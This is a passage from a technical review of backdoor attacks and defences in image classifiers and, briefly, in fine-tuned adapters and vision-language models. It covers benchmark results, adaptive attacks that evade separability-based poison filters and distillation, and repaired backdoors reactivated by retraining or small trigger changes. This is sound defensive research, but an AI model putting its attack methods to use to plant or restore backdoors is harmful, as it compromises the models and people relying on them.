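Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100, with ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half. Some of this variation may come from the attack, since Wu and colleagues found that the choice of images to poison matters more at low poisoning rates. If a defence removed the backdoor in half of all runs, a researcher who ran it once would have a one in two chance of reporting complete success, but the chance of three runs all succeeding would be one in eight.

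### Why two benchmarks disagree about clean accuracy

Wu and colleagues found that most defences weakened the backdoor without a large loss of clean accuracy. But Abad and colleagues found large losses of clean accuracy, including for defences that both groups tested. On CIFAR-100 with no poisoned data, networks defended with I-BAU averaged 39.6% clean accuracy, about half that of the undefended networks.

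Part of the difference comes from what the summaries cover. Wu and colleagues base theirs on a single network, PreAct-ResNet18, while Abad and colleagues average over four, including a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of small squares. Many defences did especially badly with the transformer on CIFAR-100. ImageNet-1K is also much harder than any dataset in Wu and colleagues' tests.

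The default settings probably explain much of the rest. Wu and colleagues varied the main setting of several defences on CIFAR-10 and found that some worked well only in a narrow range. Defences that remove neurons were particularly sensitive. With Neural Attention Distillation, giving the attention maps too much weight reduced accuracy on clean images, while too little weight left the Blended attack working. Settings chosen for CIFAR-10 could easily fail on datasets with 100 or 1,000 classes. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that using default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are.

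The low figures are still relevant because a company that downloads a defence and runs it unchanged would get the default settings. They measure how well published code works on a new task, whereas a tuned comparison would measure what the method can achieve when an expert tunes it. Running I-BAU with both sets of settings on the same four CIFAR-100 networks would show how much of the disagreement comes from tuning.

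### Eleven recommendations

Abad and colleagues ask researchers to publish their code with every paper, report the time a defence takes on the same hardware as an undefended model, and show what the defence does to a clean model. Their own runs show why testing on a clean model matters, but that test is not enough on its own. On ImageNet-1K, the clean accuracy of Anti-Backdoor Learning was 69.7% with no poison and fell to 0.2% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

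They want repeated runs with a measure of the spread, and settings checked on several data sets. Researchers should choose tests for variety more than number. A good set includes simple and difficult data, different families of networks, old and recent attacks, and an attacker who adapts. The attacks should also be hard to notice in the picture, the network's internal responses and its weights. Only nine of the 183 papers measured how well an attack was hidden.

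Nearly 60% of the defences act on a finished model, and Abad and colleagues recommend more work on protecting the data and the training process. They also suggest combining general defences with ones designed for a particular use.

Finally, they call for standard test procedures and a public list of baseline results, so that each group does not have to repeat months of computing. Such a list could build on BackdoorBench, which already has a public leaderboard and lets researchers download the poisoned models behind it. The eleven recommendations do not include photographs or pre-processing tests, which attack papers would need to support their claims about robustness.

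The review's experiments cover only image classification and fewer than a tenth of the defences in its literature count. That count covers only nine conferences and no journals. The authors had to add STRIP and Fine-Pruning by hand because neither had appeared at those conferences.

### Benchmarks published in 2026

Competition organisers can choose the test models and keep them from entrants, which makes it harder to tune a defence to the test. TrojAI, a US research programme, held competitions in detecting models with backdoors. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (February 2026) counts BadNets and Neural Cleanse among the foundations of the field. Entrants succeed in these competitions by recognising tampered models, so their results would not show whether a trigger still works after image compression or when captured by a camera.

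Two papers from the autumn of 2026 concern the side effects of defences. *TARE* (2026) calls for comparing the model with a "never-poisoned twin", much as Abad and colleagues do. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes overall clean accuracy from the preservation of normal performance. For example, a repaired model that corrects 50 old mistakes and makes 50 new ones has the same clean accuracy as before, but its owner may care about the new mistakes.

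*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (October 2026) examines the neglected question of how well attacks are hidden, comparing the traces that ten attacks leave in images, in a network's internal responses and in its weights. The main comparison uses ResNet-18, because all ten attacks were available for it, and the wider benchmark adds a VGG network and a small vision transformer. Attacks that leave few traces in the weights often need more access or work under tighter constraints, so the paper warns against reading its results as a ranking of attack strength.

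## Tests in which one side knows the other's method

Benchmarks run each attack and defence largely as published. In practice, an attacker can read about a defence before choosing a trigger, and a defender can study a published attack before choosing a filter. An adaptive test lets one side design its method to counter the other's, and the results can be very different from those of a benchmark.

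### Why passing a list of defences shows little

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that nobody can detect a backdoor without assuming something about the data or the attack. For example, Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, and Spectral Signatures assumes that the network represents poisoned pictures differently from clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. An attack that gets past eight published defences may do so only because it violates their known assumptions, and it may not yet have been tested against a defence designed to stop it. Jiang and colleagues tried such a defence against their own colour-shift attack, and found that recolouring the pictures nearly disabled the attack.

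*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed to survive distillation, in which a defender trains a new model to copy the old one's answers on clean pictures. Distillation usually removes a backdoor because the clean pictures don't contain the trigger. The trigger in this attack is a pattern that already occurs in many clean pictures, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 96% after distillation. Distillation is therefore unsafe against an attacker who expects it, but a defender who knew to look for common patterns might do better.

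The number of variants an attacker tries also affects the result. If one in ten variants of an attack gets past a fixed list of defences by luck, an attacker who tries 30 independent variants has a 96% chance of finding at least one that does.

Defence papers have the reverse problem, because their authors know the attacks in advance and the attacks are not changed in response. Some papers do test an attacker who adapts to the defence, but the test is weak if the attacker adapts poorly. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defence that relies on networks learning poisoned pictures quickly. Its adaptive attacker tried to slow this learning and reached an ASR of 99.99%, which the defence reduced to 0%. This is good evidence only if the network did learn the poisoned pictures more slowly, since otherwise the defence was tested against an ordinary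 backdoor.

### What each side knows, can reach and has tuned

A fair adaptive test should state the following for both sides:

| | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The defence's general idea, its code or its exact settings | The type of trigger, the target class or the poisoning rate |
| Access | Some training pictures, the whole training process, the finished weights or only the model's answers | The training set, the weights, and how many clean pictures |
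| Tuning | How many variants she tried, and whether she tried them against this defence | How many settings she tried, and whether she chose them using triggered pictures |

In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), for example, the attacker knows the defence and can see all the training data, but can influence training only by adding poisoned images. Tests should be equally careful about what they assume the defender can access. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) points out that most leading repair methods assume a supply of suitable extra data, which a real defender may not have.

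It also matters which side acts last. An attacker who has released a poisoned data set cannot change it when a better filter appears, so the defender acts last on the training data. The attacker can still change the trigger she uses on the finished model.

Defence papers should report the attacks that succeed as well as those that fail. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which concerns fine-tuned models, tests increasingly sophisticated attackers and reports in full the last two, which defeated the defence. Readers can then judge how much effort it takes to break the defence, which they could not do from a list of failed attacks.

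### Poisoned pictures that mix with clean ones

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tests the assumption shared by Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering and two newer filters, SCAn and SPECTRE. The attacker knows the assumption but controls only part of the training data. The poison includes some correctly labelled pictures that carry the trigger, which stop the network from relying on the trigger alone. The trigger is also weaker and more varied in training than when the attacker later uses it.

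They built one attack using the Blended trigger and another using small patches, each with 150 mislabelled pictures. The table compares each with an ordinary attack on CIFAR-10. For each filter, it gives the share of mislabelled poison removed, then the ASR of a model trained on the remaining data.

| | Blended | Adaptive blended | BadNets | Adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, no defence | 89.0% | 76.5% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
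| Spectral Signatures | 53.8% / 58.6% | 13.3% / 62.0% | 98.0% / 1.3% | 10.0% / 93.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% / 87.8% | 0% / 76.0% | 100% / 1.1% | 0% / 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0% / 87.8% | 0% / 78.2% | 99.1% / 1.0% | 0% / 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% / 5.7% | 6.9% / 69.0% | 100% / 0.8% | 0% / 94.8% |

SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison from six ordinary attacks but almost none from the adaptive ones. The results for the other defences are less informative about the adaptive blended attack, because Activation Clustering and SCAn also missed the ordinary Blended poison, and the two versions had nearly the same attack success rate after Spectral Signatures.

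The adaptive attack uses different patches from BadNets, so Qi and colleagues ran a control with the adaptive attack's patches but without the correctly labelled pictures. SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison in that control. To avoid handicapping the defences, they also trained each poisoned model with and without random changes to the training pictures, and reported whichever result was better for the defender.

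The attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabelled pictures. On traffic signs, Spectral Signatures removed 74.4% of the adaptive patch attack's poisoned pictures, but it also discarded a quarter of the clean ones. SPECTRE failed on traffic signs even against the ordinary Blended attack, so its failure against the adaptive version is not evidence that adaptation helped.

Defences that do not rely on separation did better in some cases. Neural Cleanse's repair cut the ASR of the adaptive patch attack to 2.2%, with a clean accuracy of 89.2%. Neural Attention Distillation reduced the ASRs of the two adaptive attacks to 9.5% and 19.5%, but clean accuracy fell to about 81%. STRIP caught 99.9% of images with the adaptive patches at a false positive rate of 10%. A less conspicuous trigger could lower that detection rate to 5.3%, but the attack's ASR was then only 25.6%. An attack designed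 against one group of defences may thus be easily stopped by an older method from another group, which is a good reason to test against a varied list of defences as well as run adaptive tests.

Mo, Cheng and colleagues' earlier detector, TED, tracked how an image's representation changes from layer to layer, but Qi and colleagues' attacks got past it. The stronger version, *TED-LaST* (2025), compares images with others of the same label and gives more weight to the most informative layers. Mo and colleagues also made the attacks harder to detect by letting one trigger lead to several target classes.

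They report a precision (the share of flagged images that carry a trigger) above 90% and an F1 score above 85%. F1 combines precision with the true positive rate (the share of triggered images that the detector flags), which would be about 81% if both scores were at those minimums. If half the test images carried a trigger, the detector would then also flag about 9% of clean images, which is a lot for a system that rarely receives triggered ones. The same team designed both the detector and the stronger attacks, so an outside attacker might be able to evade the detector.

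### Backdoors that return after a repair

A repaired model with an ASR near zero no longer responds to the original trigger, but it may still contain a dormant backdoor that a small change to the model or the trigger can reactivate.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, looked for dormant backdoors by briefly retraining repaired models on 1,000 pictures, of which between one and ten were poisoned. They did the same to a clean model and to one with an "exact" repair, for which the defender knows the real trigger and trains on triggered pictures with correct labels. These are the average ASRs over four attacks on CIFAR-10, worked out from their results for each attack:

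| Model | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, never poisoned | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact repair | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP (removes neurons) | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST (fine-tuning that shifts the internal features) | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI (reconstructs the trigger) | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| PAM (Min and colleagues' own method) | 2.2% | 4.6% |

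Five of the eight models relearned the backdoor from a few pictures and the clean model did not, although all eight look equally safe by ASR alone. The ASR after a repair therefore measures whether the original trigger still works on that exact model, not whether the repair removed what the network had learned.

The difference depends on the number of poisoned pictures. Min and colleagues used five for BadNets because ten would have significantly raised the ASR of a clean model too. A dormant BadNets backdoor may therefore save an attacker only a few pictures. Plotting ASR against the number of poisoned pictures for both the dormant-backdoor model and the clean model would show the saving.

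They also mixed the weights of the backdoored and repaired models:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_{\text{backdoored}} + t\,W_{\text{repaired}}$$

For the ordinary repairs, the ASR tended to rise above 20% once the backdoored model contributed more than half of the mixture. With the exact repair, the ASR stayed low until the backdoored model contributed over 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs leave the weights too close to those of the backdoored model, and PAM is designed to move them further away.

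On CIFAR-10, PAM's main parameter was set to 0.9 for two of the attacks and 0.5 for the other two, but a defender would not know which attack she faced. The PAM paper suggests choosing the setting by clean accuracy instead, and reports that results vary little when the parameter is above 0.3.

### Small changes to the trigger

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, searched for a small change to the trigger that would make it work again on repaired models, without altering the models themselves. This raised the average attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 by 76.9 points when they had access to the model's weights and by 43.0 points when they had only its output scores.

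These gains look like strong evidence of dormant backdoors until one compares them with the results on clean models. The table gives the ASR of the altered triggers:

| Data set and network | Clean model, weights known | Repaired models, weights known | Clean model, scores only | Repaired models, scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |
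| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |

The search could change each pixel by up to about 13 brightness levels out of 255. On CIFAR-10, that was often enough to fool a model that had never had a backdoor, so most of the "reactivation" there was an ordinary adversarial attack. The repaired averages also include Neural Cleanse and Neural Attention Distillation, which had left average ASRs of 57.2% and 29.0% on ResNet-18, so some of those backdoors were still active before the search. With only the four repairs that had brought the average below 7%, the ResNet-18 figures are 92.2% and 58.5%, and the second is only 1.5 points above the clean model's. The evidence is much stronger on Tiny-ImageNet, where the gaps are 31 and 27 points.

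Zhu and colleagues propose a measure that does not depend on finding a trigger that works. The backdoor existence coefficient compares how models respond internally to triggered pictures, using the neurons most involved in the backdoor. With $S_R$ for the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models in a layer, $S_C$ for the similarity between the clean and backdoored ones, and $L$ layers, it is

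$$\text{BEC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{S_R^{(l)} - S_C^{(l)}}{1 - S_C^{(l)}}$$

The coefficient is 0 for a clean model and 1 for the original backdoored model. Many repaired models had a high coefficient although their ASR was near zero. For most attacks, a higher coefficient went with a higher ASR when the attacker knew the weights. The link was weaker when the attacker saw only the model's output scores. FT-SAM had a relatively low coefficient but the highest ASR in that test, at 75.1%, while FST had a high coefficient and an ASR of 55.3%.

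Computing the coefficient requires the trigger, the original backdoored model and a clean counterpart. Researchers have all three, but the owner of a suspect model does not, and so could not use the coefficient to check a repair.

### How much access the attacker needs

Min and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker usually cannot change a repaired model's weights. But owners often retrain a model on new pictures, and an attacker who contributes a few of those pictures could restore the backdoor without changing the weights herself. The retraining test is realistic for these owners, but much less so for owners who never update their models.

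Min and colleagues also propose an attack that they describe as needing only queries. It adds a small computed change to each triggered picture and raised the ASR by 66.1 points on average. But computing the change requires a retrained copy of the repaired model, which an attacker who can only send in pictures does not have. The attacker could repair and retrain their own copy of the backdoored model, but might not know which repair method the owner used. When Min and colleagues tested changes computed for one repair method on models repaired with others, the average ASR was 32.1%, which is probably closer to what such an attacker could achieve.

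An early version of the attack also fooled clean models, so a penalty was added to discourage this. The low attack success rate on clean models is partly a result of that penalty, but it still shows that some changes work only on models that once had a backdoor.

Zhu and colleagues tested an attacker who practises on models she has repaired herself. The average ASR was 85.2% against I-BAU, 80.6% against SAU (another repair method) and 70.3% against FST. Their figures for FT-SAM are unreliable because all seven are identical to the I-BAU figures in the test with known weights, probably through a copying error. If the error is in the I-BAU column, the 76.9-point average is also wrong.

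They also tested a defender who adds random noise to every submitted picture, and they list this defence as a limitation of their attack. But the noise helped the defender little in their results. At the strongest noise level, clean accuracy fell to between 67% and 70%, and the attack success rate (ASR) was still between 57% and 75%.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) support the main finding about retraining in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They retrained models repaired with ANP, SAU or BTI, and the ASR rose above 80% in most cases, while clean models were resistant. They argue that because PAM depends on BTI to reconstruct the trigger, it is weak against backdoors that overlap with what the network uses for its ordinary task. Their defence, BI-BAU, trains the model on pictures altered to resemble triggered ones while keeping their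 original content. They report that it keeps the ASR low after reactivation attacks, including for these overlapping backdoors.

The finding also extends beyond image classifiers. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports that a repaired adapter's ASR rose from 0% to 100% after one pass through five poisoned examples (an adapter is a small add-on used to fine-tune a large model). The base model and a harmlessly trained adapter stayed at 0%.

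*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) comes closest to the curve suggested above, reporting the ASR after retraining on between 10 and 500 poisoned samples. Fifty samples were enough to restore a high ASR after two older repairs, while the paper's own method, OrthoPurify, withstood more. The comparison includes an undefended backdoored model but no model that never had a backdoor, so it can rank the repairs but cannot show whether OrthoPurify makes a model as hard to poison as a clean one.
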